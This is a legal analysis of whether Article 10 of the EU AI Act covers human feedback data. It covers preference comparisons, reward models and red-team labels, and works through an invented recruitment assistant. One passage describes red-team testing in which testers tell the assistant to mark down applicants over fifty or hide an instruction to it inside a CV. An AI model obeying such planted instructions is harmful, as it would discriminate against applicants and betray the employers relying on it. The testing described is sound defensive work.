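# Does Article 10 of the EU AI Act cover human preference and feedback data?

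## What Article 10 requires and how human feedback data are made

The Artificial Intelligence Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024. It bans a short list of practices, places strict duties on uses of AI that it classes as high-risk, and places few or no duties on most other software. Article 10, one of the strict duties, requires a company building a high-risk AI system to properly manage the data used to build it and to ensure that the data are relevant, representative and as free of errors as possible.

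Language models depend on human feedback data, which Article 10 does not name. Developers first train a model on very large amounts of text, then ask people to judge its answers and use the judgements to change how it behaves. The records of these judgements are human feedback data, and they include comparisons of two answers, rankings, scores, and labels on attempts to make the model misbehave. Whether they count as training, validation or testing data under Article 10 depends partly on the wording of the Act and partly on how developers use them.

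### Systems, models and high-risk uses

The Act regulates AI systems and general-purpose AI models separately, and Article 10 belongs to the rules for systems. The European Commission's online text of *Article 3* defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works with some degree of autonomy and infers from its input how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions (Article 3(1)). It defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently do a wide range of tasks, and can be built into many different applications (Article 3(63)). JD Supra's *Zooming in on AI* points out that the Act does not define "AI model" in general.

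The nearest substitute is in the recitals, the numbered paragraphs before the articles that explain their purpose and help courts to interpret them but create no duties of their own. *Recital 97*, in the Future of Life Institute's online copy of the Act, describes models as essential components of AI systems that "do not constitute AI systems on their own". A model becomes a system only when something is added, such as a user interface, so a chatbot is a system but the language model behind it is a model. The recital also lists reinforcement learning, the technique behind much feedback training, among the ordinary ways of training a general-purpose model, but it contains nothing on where the rewards come from.

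An AI system and the model inside it can come from different companies. Under the Act, a provider is whoever develops a system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under their own name. A downstream provider is the provider of an AI system that includes a model, whether the model is its own or another company's. Chapter III, which contains Article 10, places its data duties on providers of high-risk AI systems. Chapter V (Articles 51 to 56) sets separate rules for providers of general-purpose models, including the Article 53 duty to publish a summary of training content. According to recital 97, a company that puts its own model into its own system and markets the result has to follow both sets of rules.

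Article 6(1) classifies an AI system as high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of one, and that product is covered by the EU product laws in Annex I and must pass a third-party conformity assessment. Article 6(2) adds systems whose use is listed in Annex III, which includes biometrics, education, employment and law enforcement.

### The text of Article 10

The Digital Omnibus on AI, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, amended the Act with effect from 27 July 2026. Its changes to Article 10 are small. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that it replaced paragraphs 1 and 6, deleted paragraph 5, and left paragraphs 2, 3 and 4 unchanged. The European Commission provides the amended text online in *Article 10*.

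Paragraph 1 applies to high-risk AI systems whose development involves "the training of AI models with data". Providers must develop these systems on the basis of training, validation and testing data sets that meet the quality criteria in the following paragraphs, "whenever such data sets are used". On their ordinary meaning, those last words apply the criteria to whichever kinds of data set a provider uses, without requiring it to have all three. The paragraph also mixes the Act's two main terms, since the duty concerns systems but the training is of models.

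Paragraph 2 is about process. It calls for data governance and management practices that suit the purpose of the system, and it lists eight matters that those practices must deal with:

- (a) the design choices that bear on the data;
- (b) how the provider collected the data and where they came from, and, for personal data, why somebody first collected them;
- (c) preparation, with "annotation, labelling, cleaning, updating, enrichment and aggregation" as examples;
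- (d) the assumptions behind the data, especially about what they should measure and represent;
- (e) whether enough suitable data are available;
- (f) possible biases that could endanger health or safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination;
- (g) measures to find, prevent and reduce those biases;
- (h) gaps and shortcomings that stand in the way of compliance, and how to deal with them.

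Point (f) puts special emphasis on cases "where data outputs influence inputs for future operations". The Future of Life Institute's *Recital 67*, which gives the background to Article 10, calls these cases feedback loops. The term describes a system whose past results return to it as data, so that an early bias can grow. It does not refer to human feedback as such.

Point (c) lists labelling as something a provider does to data. Recital 67 also treats labels as part of the data, saying that data sets for training, validation and testing, "including the labels", should be relevant and sufficiently representative. The operative text of Article 10 does not repeat that phrase.

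Paragraph 3 requires data sets to be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, "to the best extent possible", complete and free of errors. The standard for all of these is the purpose that the provider has given the system, so a data set that is good enough for one product may fall short for another. The data must also have suitable statistical properties, where applicable with regard to the people or groups on whom the system will be used, such as the people whose credit a scoring tool assesses. A provider may meet these requirements in each data set separately or in several taken together, so one data set can make up for what another lacks.

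Under paragraph 4, the data must reflect the particular geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional circumstances in which people will use the system, as far as the system's purpose requires. A provider that sells a triage tool to rural clinics in Portugal could hardly rely only on records from large hospitals in Germany.

The deleted paragraph 5 allowed providers to process sensitive personal data, such as data on health or ethnic origin, to find and correct bias. That permission is now in a new Article 4a, which extends it to more companies. Paragraphs 1 and 6 of Article 10 now refer to Article 4a(1) instead.

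Under paragraph 6, the requirements apply "only to the testing data sets" of high-risk systems that involve no model training, such as programs that apply rules engineers wrote by hand. The Commission's summary, printed above the article, however, extends the requirements to all data sets in high-risk systems, even where no model is trained. The summary is marked as having no legal force, so providers should follow paragraph 6 on this point.

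### Training, validation, testing and input data

Article 10 applies to three kinds of data, which Article 3 defines. Article 3(29) defines training data as "data used for training an AI system through fitting its learnable parameters". Learnable parameters are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts. Fitting changes them in many small steps to bring the model's output closer to a target. Under this wording, data are training data if the fitting uses them, whether they are photographs, sensor readings or opinions.

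Article 3(30) defines validation data as data used to evaluate the trained system and to tune "its non-learnable parameters and its learning process". Non-learnable parameters are settings that developers choose, such as the size of each adjustment during training or the number of passes over the data. One stated aim of this tuning is to avoid underfitting, where a model learns too little from its examples, and overfitting, where it learns them too closely and does badly on new ones. Article 3(31) adds that a validation data set may be separate from the training set or part of it, with a fixed or variable split.

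Article 3(32) defines testing data as data used for an independent evaluation that confirms the system's expected performance before it goes on the market or into service, so not all data used in tests qualify.

Article 3(33) defines input data as data that a system receives or directly acquires and uses to produce its output, such as a question that a user types into a chatbot. Article 10 does not mention input data, so its quality criteria do not apply to data merely because a system processes them.

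All these definitions classify data by use. The same records could be training data in one project, validation data in another and testing data in a third, and if a company uses old test records to train its next version, they become training data. The definitions do not distinguish data that people made for the purpose from data found on the internet. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up version of the Act, shows that the Omnibus did not change Article 3(29) to (33).

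### When the duties start

Article 10 does not yet bind anyone. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), it will apply from 2 December 2027 to the systems in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the products that Annex I covers. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same dates. In the recitals to the Omnibus, the legislators say that late technical standards and slow work on national oversight and conformity assessment made compliance more burdensome than they had expected. Providers were supposed to rely on the standards to work out what general duties like those in Article 10 require in practice.

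The amended Article 111(2) also exempts high-risk systems released before the relevant date from the new rules, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed. Developers of language models often release updated versions, and Article 111(2) has no test for whether another round of feedback training is a significant change in design.

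Whether Article 10 applies to a product also depends on which of Annex I's two sections covers it. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026), the high-risk rules apply directly to Section A products, which include toys, radio equipment and medical devices. For Section B products, such as cars, aircraft and trains, the Act relies on each sector's own legislation to adopt AI requirements, and Article 10 does not apply directly. The Omnibus moved machinery from Section A to Section B. The Commission must also adopt rules by 2 August 2027 that may exempt Section A products from parts of Articles 9 to 15, including Article 10, where the products' own legislation already protects people at least as well.

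### How developers collect and use human feedback

Human feedback data come from post-training, all the training that follows a model's first large-scale training on general data. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) divides this method into three steps that developers repeat: collecting feedback, fitting a reward model to it, and optimising the policy model, which produces the answers and is the model released to users. A full account of how developers use human judgement also includes one stage before these steps and two more around them.

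**Written demonstrations.** After its initial training, a model can continue a text but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. Developers commonly begin by having people write good answers to sample prompts, then train the model to imitate them. These answers, called demonstrations, are related to human feedback data but are not a form of it, because they record no judgement of anything the model produced.

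Next, the developer has the model generate two answers to the same prompt, and a rater, a person who judges model outputs, picks the better one. The prompt, the two answers and the choice together form a preference comparison. The method is appealing largely because people often find it easier to recognise a good answer than to write one. Raters can also rank several answers or give scores, and some companies collect judgements from the users of their products.

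The developer chooses the raters and sets their instructions. Casper and colleagues report that OpenAI, in work published in 2022, selected raters partly for how well they agreed with its researchers. About half were Filipino or Bangladeshi nationals, and about half were between 25 and 34 years old. At Anthropic, in the same year, 68 per cent of the raters were white.

**The reward model.** Training the policy model requires scores for far more answers than people have time to read. The developer therefore trains a second model, the reward model, to predict how highly people would score an answer. It learns from the comparisons to give the preferred answer in each pair a higher score than the rejected one, and can then score answers that no person has seen.

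**Optimisation of the policy model.** The policy model then produces new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually add a penalty to keep the model from changing too much. The raters take no part in this step. The developer may then collect comparisons of the updated model's answers and begin another round. Some newer methods omit the reward model and train the policy model directly on the comparisons.

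In **red-teaming**, people deliberately try to make a model misbehave, for example by asking it for dangerous instructions or disguising a forbidden request as a harmless one. Someone then judges each result, in the simplest case as "harmful" or "harmless", and this judgement is a red-team label. Developers use the labels to train the model to refuse certain requests, to train a separate filter that screens inputs or outputs, or to measure how well a finished product resists attack. Recital 12 of the Omnibus lists refusal training and content filtering among the safeguards that could stop a system from producing sexual images of people without their consent, but it does not discuss the data behind them.

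**Rating for evaluation.** Developers also ask raters to compare versions of a model to decide which one to keep working on or release. The record of such a comparison can look exactly like a preference comparison from training, with a prompt, two answers and a choice. Developers keep it out of the training data because a version trained on the answers used in the evaluation would look better than it is.

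### An invented example: a recruitment assistant

An invented firm illustrates the stages. It licenses a general-purpose model from another company and uses it to build a recruitment assistant that summarises applicants' CVs and ranks the applicants for each vacancy. The firm launches the assistant early in 2028 and sells it to employers in the EU under its own name. The firm is therefore the provider of an AI system and, because the system includes that model, also a downstream provider. The CVs that an employer uploads are input data.

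The assistant is a high-risk system. Point 4(a) of Annex III, in the Future of Life Institute's copy, covers recruitment and selection systems, in particular those meant "to analyse and filter job applications, and to evaluate candidates". The European Commission's *AI Act*, a general introduction to the law, also gives CV-sorting software as its example of high-risk AI in employment.

The European Commission's online text of *Article 6* exempts Annex III systems from high-risk classification if they pose no significant risk of harm, for instance because they carry out a narrow procedural task or only prepare for a human assessment. A system that profiles people never qualifies for the exemption. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026) adds that a provider relying on the exemption has to document the reasons and register the system in an EU database. The European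 Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 exempt a tool that only organises the information in CVs so that recruiters can search it. The same draft classifies a tool that scores or ranks candidates as high-risk, even if recruiters can overrule it, because they start from its ranking. The invented assistant ranks candidates, so it would be high-risk under the draft.

The firm has these records of human judgement:

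| Records | Number | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Preference comparisons of CV summaries, made by 40 raters | 20,000 | To train the assistant |
| Held-out comparisons | 500 | To choose between versions of the assistant |
| Red-team labels | 800 | To train a filter |
| Red-team labels | 200 | As a final test before release |

In each of the 20,000 comparisons, a rater saw one CV and two summaries of it and marked the better summary, with each rater making 500 judgements on average. The 500 held-out comparisons have the same form, but the firm never trains on them. For the 1,000 red-team labels, testers tried to make the assistant misbehave, for instance by telling it to mark down everyone over fifty or by hiding an instruction to it inside a CV, and labelled each output harmful or harmless. The supplier of the general-purpose model had already trained it on comparisons from its own raters, who judged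 answers on all sorts of subjects, and the recruitment firm has never seen those records.

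## Two readings of the text of Article 10

The recruitment firm's 20,000 preference comparisons are a simple case, because the firm is building a high-risk system and trains it on them. On a broad reading of Article 10, this makes the comparisons training data, so they have to meet the quality criteria in paragraphs 2 to 4. On a narrow reading, Article 10 covers the CVs, job descriptions and other material from which the assistant learns about recruitment. The comparisons would then count as the firm's instructions about how the assistant should behave, recorded in machine-readable form. Other articles of the Act would still apply to them, but Article 10 would not require the firm to show that they are representative or to examine them for bias.

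Article 10 does not apply before December 2027, so no court has had to choose between the two.

### What commentators have written

The volume *Artificial Intelligence and Fundamental Rights*, edited by Raue, von Ungern-Sternberg and colleagues (2025), includes a chapter on Article 10 by Lea Ossmann-Magiera and Lisa Markschies, legal researchers at Humboldt University in Berlin. They apply Article 10 beyond a model's first large-scale training, both to downstream providers that fine-tune a model for a specific purpose (train it further on a smaller body of data) and to companies that deploy systems that can continue to train. The chapter does not discuss reinforcement learning or human feedback, and it mentions labelling of training data only in a footnote, as one of the Act's examples of data preparation.

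Ossmann-Magiera and Markschies also cite a German commentary on the Act edited by Martini and Wendehorst, in which Braun Binder and Egli treat the list of practices in Article 10(2) as non-exhaustive. If that is right, a provider is not exempt from the paragraph just because the list does not mention collecting preferences.

Hacker (2026), in *AI in EU Law*, describes the training stage as data collection, preprocessing and "the statistical optimization of model parameters". That description would cover feedback training, but Hacker does not say so, and the section on the Act's data rules does not mention reinforcement learning, fine-tuning or feedback. The section also quotes the criteria from the Commission's stricter 2021 proposal, which required data to be "free of errors and complete". The adopted text adds "to the best extent possible", which makes the standard much easier to apply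 to opinions.

Practitioners writing in German leave the same gap. Bitkom's *Umsetzungsleitfaden zur KI-Verordnung*, an implementation guide from Germany's digital industry association, restates Article 10 and illustrates it with a city that plans its traffic using camera, sensor, weather and GPS data. That chapter does not discuss reinforcement learning, fine-tuning or feedback. The example is typical in that traffic data, like the skin images that Ossmann-Magiera and Markschies use, are observations of the world. Readers who know Article 10 only through such examples may find the narrow reading natural.

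None of these authors takes a side, so the arguments below are open on the text and belong to no particular school.

### How the Court of Justice interprets EU law

The Court of Justice of the European Union makes the final decision on how to interpret the Act, usually after a national court refers a question to it. In *Merck* (1983), the Court held that a provision must be interpreted in light of its wording, its context and the objectives of the rules it belongs to. These factors have no fixed weights, but the Court generally starts with the ordinary meaning of the words. It then looks at the definitions, the neighbouring articles and the recitals, and sometimes at the drafting history. Purpose matters most when the wording is unclear, and the Court then tends to prefer the meaning that makes the provision effective.

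The Court held in *CILFIT* (1982) that all language versions of an EU law are equally authentic. An argument that depends on one English word is therefore weak if the German word means something different. The Court also held in *Nilsson* (1998) that a recital cannot override an article. Hacker likewise insists, in criticising proposed changes to EU data protection law, that any fundamental limitation must be in the article itself.

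### The definition of training data

The broad reading starts from Article 3(29), which defines training data as data used to train an AI system by fitting its learnable parameters. The definition sets no condition on what the data describe, who made them or why. The legislators included such conditions when they wanted them. Article 3(34), for example, requires biometric data to relate to a person's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics.

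A defender of the narrow reading can answer that the definition begins with the word "data", which the Act does not define separately. If data means information about something, a rater's choice between two summaries might not qualify.

EU law offers little support for such a narrow meaning. In *Nowak* (2017), a case about a candidate who wanted to see his marked examination script, the Court held that personal data can include opinions and assessments, such as the examiner's comments. That ruling interpreted data protection law, which refers to "any information", so it is only an analogy and does not bind the Court on the AI Act. Still, an examiner's comment on a script is similar to a rater's verdict on a summary, and people ordinarily call the answers to an opinion survey data.

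The definition raises one real difficulty because it refers to the learnable parameters of the AI system, while providers often use comparisons to adjust a separate reward model that they never release. That objection concerns the training technique and would not exclude feedback data as a class.

The recitals also give the broad reading some support. Recital 12 of the European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) describes machine learning approaches as those that "learn from data how to achieve certain objectives". Preference comparisons fit this description well, since they show a model which of two attempts came closer to what the developer wanted. Recital 97 also lists reinforcement learning as a method of training on data.

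Recital 97 is only limited evidence, however, because it explains what a general-purpose model is, and the Act covers those models in a separate chapter. Reinforcement learning also does not always need a data set. A program can learn chess by playing against itself, using wins and losses as its signal, without anyone assembling examples first.

Article 10(1) allows for such cases, because its criteria apply "whenever such data sets are used". The chess program has no set of training examples to check, but a firm that has paid 40 people for 20,000 judgements and stores those judgements for training does have one. On the wording alone, the broad reading is clearly stronger.

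### Data sets, splits and labels

The narrow reading fits the surrounding vocabulary better. Training, validation and testing sets are standard in supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples that come with the right answer. A developer might take 10,000 chest scans, each with a doctor's diagnosis, train on 8,000 and split the rest between tuning and testing. Article 3(31) reflects this practice by allowing a validation set to be a "fixed or variable split" of the training set.

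Feedback training looks different, because the collection of judgements grows as the model changes and much of the optimisation uses answers that no rater has seen. The technical documentation rules seem to confirm the link between labelling and supervised learning, because point 2(d) of the European Commission's *Annex 4* requires providers to describe, where relevant, "labelling procedures (e.g. for supervised learning)".

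The "e.g." weakens that last argument, since an example does not exclude other cases. The same point of the annex also requires a description of the training methodologies and techniques and of how the provider obtained and selected the data, and it does not limit this requirement to one kind of learning.

A more basic answer is that fitting a reward model to comparisons is itself a form of supervised learning, in which the rater's choice serves as the label, as the doctor's diagnosis does. The recruitment firm's 20,000 comparisons are an ordinary labelled collection, and the firm has held back 500 others. Collecting comparisons repeatedly does not take them outside the Act's vocabulary either, since Article 10(2)(c) lists "updating" among the ways providers prepare data.

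The broad reading also relies on the mention of annotation and labelling in Article 10(2)(c). Marking one summary as better than another is annotation in any normal sense. A narrow reader could object that annotation describes data that already exist, as when someone writes "tumour" on a scan, whereas a rater judges something the model has just generated. But Article 10(2)(c) does not limit what a provider may label. The words "including the labels" in recital 67 cannot create a duty that the article lacks, but they can confirm that a label is part of the data set and is treated the same way.

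The rater's choice, or label, is most of what a comparison contributes to training. Without it, the firm would have a CV and two machine-written summaries, but nothing to show the model which summary to imitate. A rule that covered the summaries but exempted the choice would therefore leave out the more important part of the record.

The quality management rules in the European Commission's *Article 17* also cover labelling. Paragraph 1(f) requires systems and procedures for data management, including data labelling, filtration, retention and "any other operation regarding the data" that a provider performs before, and for the purpose of, putting the system on the market. Feedback training happens in that period, so it is hard to argue that the Act's data requirements end after the first round of training. However, paragraph 1(f) does not identify which data fall under Article 10, and it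 would require orderly handling of the comparisons even if the narrow reading were correct.

The drafting history offers some support for both readings. The Commission's 2021 proposal defined AI partly through a list of techniques. Liza's *Challenges of Enforcing Regulations in Artificial Intelligence Act* reports that this list included supervised, unsupervised and reinforcement learning, so the drafters are unlikely to have overlooked reinforcement learning when they wrote Article 10. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to add a sentence to Article 10(1) on techniques that need no labelled input data, such as unsupervised and reinforcement learning. It would have required the data sets used for these techniques, such as those for testing and verification, to meet the quality criteria.

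That sentence is not in the final Act. It suggests that Parliament did not expect reinforcement learning to involve the usual kind of training sets, which favours the narrow reading. But the sentence was about techniques that do not use labels, and human feedback consists largely of labels. Because it was removed, the Act also has no special rule for reinforcement learning that a provider could invoke.

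### Information about the world or instructions to the system

The best argument for the narrow reading compares preference data to a written policy, and it does not depend on vocabulary. Suppose the recruitment firm writes a policy telling its assistant to keep summaries under 150 words, put qualifications first and never guess an applicant's age. Nobody would call this policy a data set or ask whether it is statistically representative. If the firm expresses the same wishes through thousands of choices between summaries, it is arguably doing the same kind of thing. A related argument compares raters to quality inspectors, who send back poor work without producing information about the world.

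Several provisions fit this view. Article 10(2)(d) requires assumptions about what the data "are supposed to measure and represent", and a command does not measure anything. Ossmann-Magiera and Markschies take accuracy to mean that the information in the data corresponds to reality, a test that fits preferences poorly. Annex IV also treats the provider's aims separately from the training data. Point 2(b) covers the design specifications, including what the system is designed to optimise for, and point 2(d) covers the training data.

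But the firm writes a policy itself, and anyone can read it, whereas the comparisons come from 40 people who may each apply the firm's guidance differently. The model learns whatever patterns there are in their choices, including ones nobody intended. If most raters happen to like summaries that describe applicants as confident, the assistant will learn to write that way even though the guidance contained nothing about confidence. The firm can find this out only by examining the records, much as it would examine any other data.

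Seen this way, Article 10(2)(d) suits feedback data rather well. The firm assumes that a rater's choice stands for something, perhaps the usefulness of a summary to a recruiter. This assumption about what the data represent may be wrong, because raters who have never hired anyone may choose the summary that reads more smoothly. The German text further weakens the objection based on the word "measure". As Bitkom reproduces it, the text refers to information that the provider intends to have "erfasst und dargestellt" (captured and represented), and a record can capture a judgement without measuring a physical fact.

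The distinction between information and instruction is also hard to draw in other cases. When a recruiter grades old applications as strong or weak and a firm trains a model on the grades, the grades are a standard example of training data, but they are also judgements that direct the model towards one kind of applicant. Written demonstrations are another problem for the narrow reading. Training a model to imitate sample answers is ordinary supervised learning, but each answer is also an instruction about how to behave.

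Article 10(3) does not require perfectly accurate data. Ossmann-Magiera and Markschies stress that providers can meet its requirements to different degrees. Liza, writing about the 2021 proposal, found "free of errors" hard to assess in unsupervised learning because the data have no explicit human labels and the meaning of "error" is unclear. Preference comparisons do have such labels, so a firm can look for misclicks, reversed entries and raters who ignored the guidance, even if there is no fact about which summary was better.

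The argument is partly right. The guidance that the firm gives its raters is an instruction, and a broad reading need not treat it as data. It would more naturally be one of the "relevant design choices" in Article 10(2)(a), which the firm has to manage because they shape the data set.

### The people in Article 10(3)

When Article 10(3) deals with the statistical properties of data, the only people it mentions are those on whom customers will use the system, which for the recruitment assistant means applicants. Article 10 never mentions raters. If the legislators had wanted to regulate collections of opinion, one might expect a rule about whose opinions a provider should collect, since that is a basic question about any survey.

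The omission counts against the broad reading, but it does not decide the scope of the article. The European Commission's text qualifies the reference to persons with "including, where applicable", so the reference need not apply to every data set. For example, a lift's safety component may learn from vibration readings that concern no particular group of people, and those readings would still be training data.

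Comparisons also contain information about the people whom Article 10(3) does mention. Each of the firm's records includes an applicant's CV. If few of the CVs came from women or people over fifty, the data set could be inadequate for those groups, whoever the raters were. Article 10(3) can therefore be applied to feedback data without considering the raters. Whether it also requires a suitable mix of raters is a separate question about the content of the duty.

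### The duties in Articles 9, 15 and 17

The narrow reading is harder to reject because it would not leave feedback data wholly unregulated. Several other duties would still apply. Article 9 requires a risk management system throughout the life of a high-risk system. Article 9(5), which Bitkom prints in German, requires providers to eliminate or reduce the risks they identify, as far as technically feasible, through suitable design and development. Providers must also test the system against metrics and thresholds they set in advance.

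Article 15 adds duties on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Recital 75, which explains robustness, suggests technical solutions "to prevent or minimize harmful or otherwise undesirable behaviour". That is a fair description of what much feedback training is for. Article 17 requires procedures for design control, design verification and quality assurance. One could sensibly read Article 10 as covering the material from which a system learns its subject, and the other three articles as covering how a provider steers the system's behaviour.

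Recital 65 appears to support this division. It provides that measures against foreseeable misuse "should not require specific additional training" of the high-risk system, although it encourages providers to consider such training. The recital concerns the rules on risk management, and training a model to refuse improper requests is the sort of measure it covers.

Yet the recital describes the measure as training. If a provider trains the system on raters' judgements, as encouraged, it is hard to explain why those judgements are not training data. Recital 65 limits when a provider must carry out such training but does not address which rules govern the data used.

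The Act's requirements are meant to overlap, so the existence of other duties is also weaker evidence that Article 10 excludes feedback data than it may seem. Choosing which CVs to use in the earliest stage of training is a design choice that creates risks, so Articles 9 and 17 apply to it, but nobody concludes that Article 10 does not. Recital 66 lists risk management and the quality of data sets together as requirements for the same systems. Under Article 9(4), providers must consider how the requirements interact when applied together.

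A provider may also find different problems under each duty. A test under Article 9 or 15 starts from a risk someone has thought of or a result someone has decided to measure. Article 10 requires the provider to examine where the data came from and what biases they may contain. If the firm's raters shared an unnoticed dislike of informal English, a test of the summaries' factual accuracy could miss the effect.

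### Purpose and the risk of a gap

According to Recital 67, the data rules exist so that high-quality data helps a high-risk system perform safely and as intended, and keeps it from becoming a source of unlawful discrimination. The stage of training at which discrimination entered makes no difference to the person affected.

Under the narrow reading, the recruitment firm might examine its past applications and remove hiring decisions that favoured men, as Article 10(2)(g) would lead it to do. It might then pay raters to compare summaries, and they might consistently choose those that emphasise an unbroken career. The assistant would learn to present continuous employment as a strength and to dwell on gaps. Its summaries would be less favourable to applicants who took parental leave, more of them women than men. The firm would have removed a bias from its past applications and introduced a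 similar one through the raters' choices, but Article 10 would have required it to check only the applications.

Under the narrow reading, a provider could end up in this position without bad intentions, but one that wanted to avoid the checks could also do so deliberately. It could convert demonstrations into comparisons by pairing each good sample answer with a poor one and recording that a rater preferred the good one. The Court prefers interpretations that keep a provision effective, which counts against a reading that makes the checks so easy to avoid.

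Fundamental rights support the same reading. In the introduction to the volume by Raue and colleagues, Antje von Ungern-Sternberg writes that the Court must ensure that EU legislation is interpreted in conformity with those rights, and that this applies all the more to the Act because it refers to them so often. The Court has accepted far-reaching consequences for the sake of protection before. According to Hacker, in *Meta v Bundeskartellamt* it extended the strict rules on sensitive personal data to data that merely allow someone to infer a sensitive fact, such as a person's religion. Hacker says this has "profound implications for AI training".

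However, Article 1 also lists the internal market and support for innovation among the Act's purposes, and the introduction to the volume by Raue and colleagues warns that authorities have construed some data protection duties too broadly. Feedback is also one of the main ways developers make models safer. If extra paperwork led a small company to use less feedback, the people Article 10 is meant to protect might be worse off.

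This is a serious concern, but the Act addresses it by limiting how strict the duties are. Governance practices need only be "appropriate for the intended purpose", and data need only be free of errors as far as possible. Under Article 17(2), the quality management system has to be proportionate to the provider's size. A small firm could perhaps satisfy Article 10 with a short record of who its raters were, what it told them and how often they disagreed. Exempting all feedback data, whatever their effect on applicants, seems a needlessly broad way to spare small firms that work.

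### Legal certainty and fines

Article 99 allows fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, on providers that breach their duties for high-risk systems. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two. The Court has long held that EU rules must let people know the extent of their obligations, and it applies this requirement more strictly where the rules have financial consequences. A defender of the narrow reading can argue that a provider who reads about data sets, splits and errors will think of CVs and scans, and that if Parliament and the Council meant to include opinions about a chatbot's answers, they should have said so.

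Commentators agree that Article 10 is vague. Ossmann-Magiera and Markschies find the duties on bias in paragraph 2(f) and (g) hard to navigate because so much depends on the circumstances, and the article leaves "appropriate" undefined. But their complaint concerns what a provider must do to comply, and it applies equally to CVs. The definition in Article 3(29), which determines whether a given record is training data, is among the clearer parts of the Act. The Court accepts that judges may clarify a rule gradually without breaching the principle of legal certainty, provided that a person affected could reasonably foresee the result, and it expects companies to take legal advice. A provider that trains a high-risk system on recorded judgements can foresee that a court may call them training data. If the provider made an honest mistake, Article 99(7) lets the authority consider whether the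 breach was intentional or negligent when it sets the fine.

The narrow reading also has a problem with legal certainty. A provider would have to separate human labels that inform a system from those that instruct it, and the Act has no test for doing so. The recruiter's grades, the sample summaries and the raters' choices could each be classed as either. Under the broad reading, the provider only has to ask whether it used the records to fit the system's parameters. Under the Court's method, the broad reading is more likely to prevail, at least for comparisons that a provider of a high-risk system has collected and used to train the system directly.

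## The view that general-purpose models answer to Article 53 instead

The recruitment firm must comply with Article 10 because it provides a high-risk system. An AI laboratory that trains a general-purpose model on its raters' judgements usually provides only the model, so it comes under Chapter V, which does not include Article 10. On this view, most of the preference comparisons that laboratories hold are outside Article 10 whatever "training data" means, and the laboratories' duties come mainly from Article 53.

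### Who owes which duty

The company that supplied the recruitment firm's model is not the provider of the recruitment assistant. It sells a model that can translate contracts, write computer code or summarise CVs, and it has not given the model any of the purposes in Annex III. Chapter V therefore applies to the company. The European Commission's *Article 53* lists four main duties for such a company: write technical documentation, give information to companies that build the model into their systems, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training content.

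A company cannot avoid Chapter V by selling only a chatbot built on its model. According to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a model also counts as placed on the market when the company builds it into its own system and offers that system to others. The only exception is when the company uses the model purely for internal processes that are not essential to what it offers third parties, the use does not affect people's rights, and the model does not pose systemic risk. Article 10 could also apply to the chatbot, but only if the chatbot were high-risk.

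Article 55 adds duties for models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes when training has used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The table compares the three articles' data requirements, using the amended text that Osborne Clarke reproduces.

| | Article 10 | Article 53 | Article 55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Providers of high-risk systems | Providers of general-purpose models | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk |
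| Quality standard | Relevant; complete and free of errors as far as possible | None | None |
| Representativeness | Sufficient for the system's purpose | None | None |
| Bias | Examine the data; prevent and reduce bias | Document methods of detecting bias, where applicable | No specific check of data; assess and reduce systemic risks |
| Documentation | Separate duty in Article 11 | For authorities on request and for downstream providers | Adds testing, alignment and fine-tuning |
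| Publication | None | Public training summary | None |
| Start date | December 2027 or August 2028 | August 2025 | August 2025 |

Article 53 addresses bias through the technical documentation set out in Annex XI. A provider must describe where its data came from, how it obtained and selected the data, and any methods it used to detect unsuitable sources and identifiable biases. A provider that used no such methods has little to describe, and Article 53 does not require it to start using them. Providers of open-source models are exempt from this documentation unless their models pose systemic risk.

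Article 55 could apply to feedback data indirectly. The Act's definition of systemic risk includes foreseeable harm to fundamental rights that can spread at scale along the value chain, and providers must assess the sources of such risks. If a provider's raters consistently marked down answers written in some dialect, and the model was very widely used, their comparisons might be one such source. But this duty applies only to the largest or most capable models, and it sets no standard for the comparisons.

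### The Commission's proposal of 2021

The Commission's original proposal had no rules for general-purpose models. The copy kept by Digital Policy Alert, a service that tracks technology regulation, defines a provider as someone who develops an AI system or has one developed, and has no separate category for models. *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, an introduction to the Act, confirms that the first draft omitted these models and links their later inclusion to the rapid spread of generative AI.

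The proposal for the Act had no separate role for model suppliers, but its Article 10 already referred to "the training of models with data". The phrase distinguished systems built by machine learning from those that follow hand-written rules. The word "models" in today's Article 10(1) is therefore weak evidence that the legislators wanted the article to bind model suppliers.

The 2021 definition of training data also listed "the weights of a neural network" among the learnable parameters, and the models that now produce text are neural networks. The final definition leaves out the quoted words, but the omission probably changes nothing, because weights are the standard example of a learnable parameter.

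### The Council's position of 2022

The Council of the European Union, which represents the national governments, wanted to extend the high-risk requirements to general-purpose technology. Its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), the text put to ministers, added a title on "general purpose AI systems". It covered these systems even if the provider marketed them as pre-trained models, so it could have applied to the recruitment firm's supplier.

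Any such system that customers might use as a high-risk system, or as a component of one, would have had to meet the high-risk requirements, including Article 10. These requirements would have applied only after the Commission had adapted them, through secondary rules called implementing acts, to the technology and to the way companies supply it to one another.

Article 10 measures data against a system's intended purpose, and a general-purpose system has no single purpose. The Council addressed this in its Article 4b(6) by treating every possible high-risk use as the purpose. Without some adaptation, the supplier might have had to check whether its comparisons suited recruitment, exam marking and credit scoring all at once.

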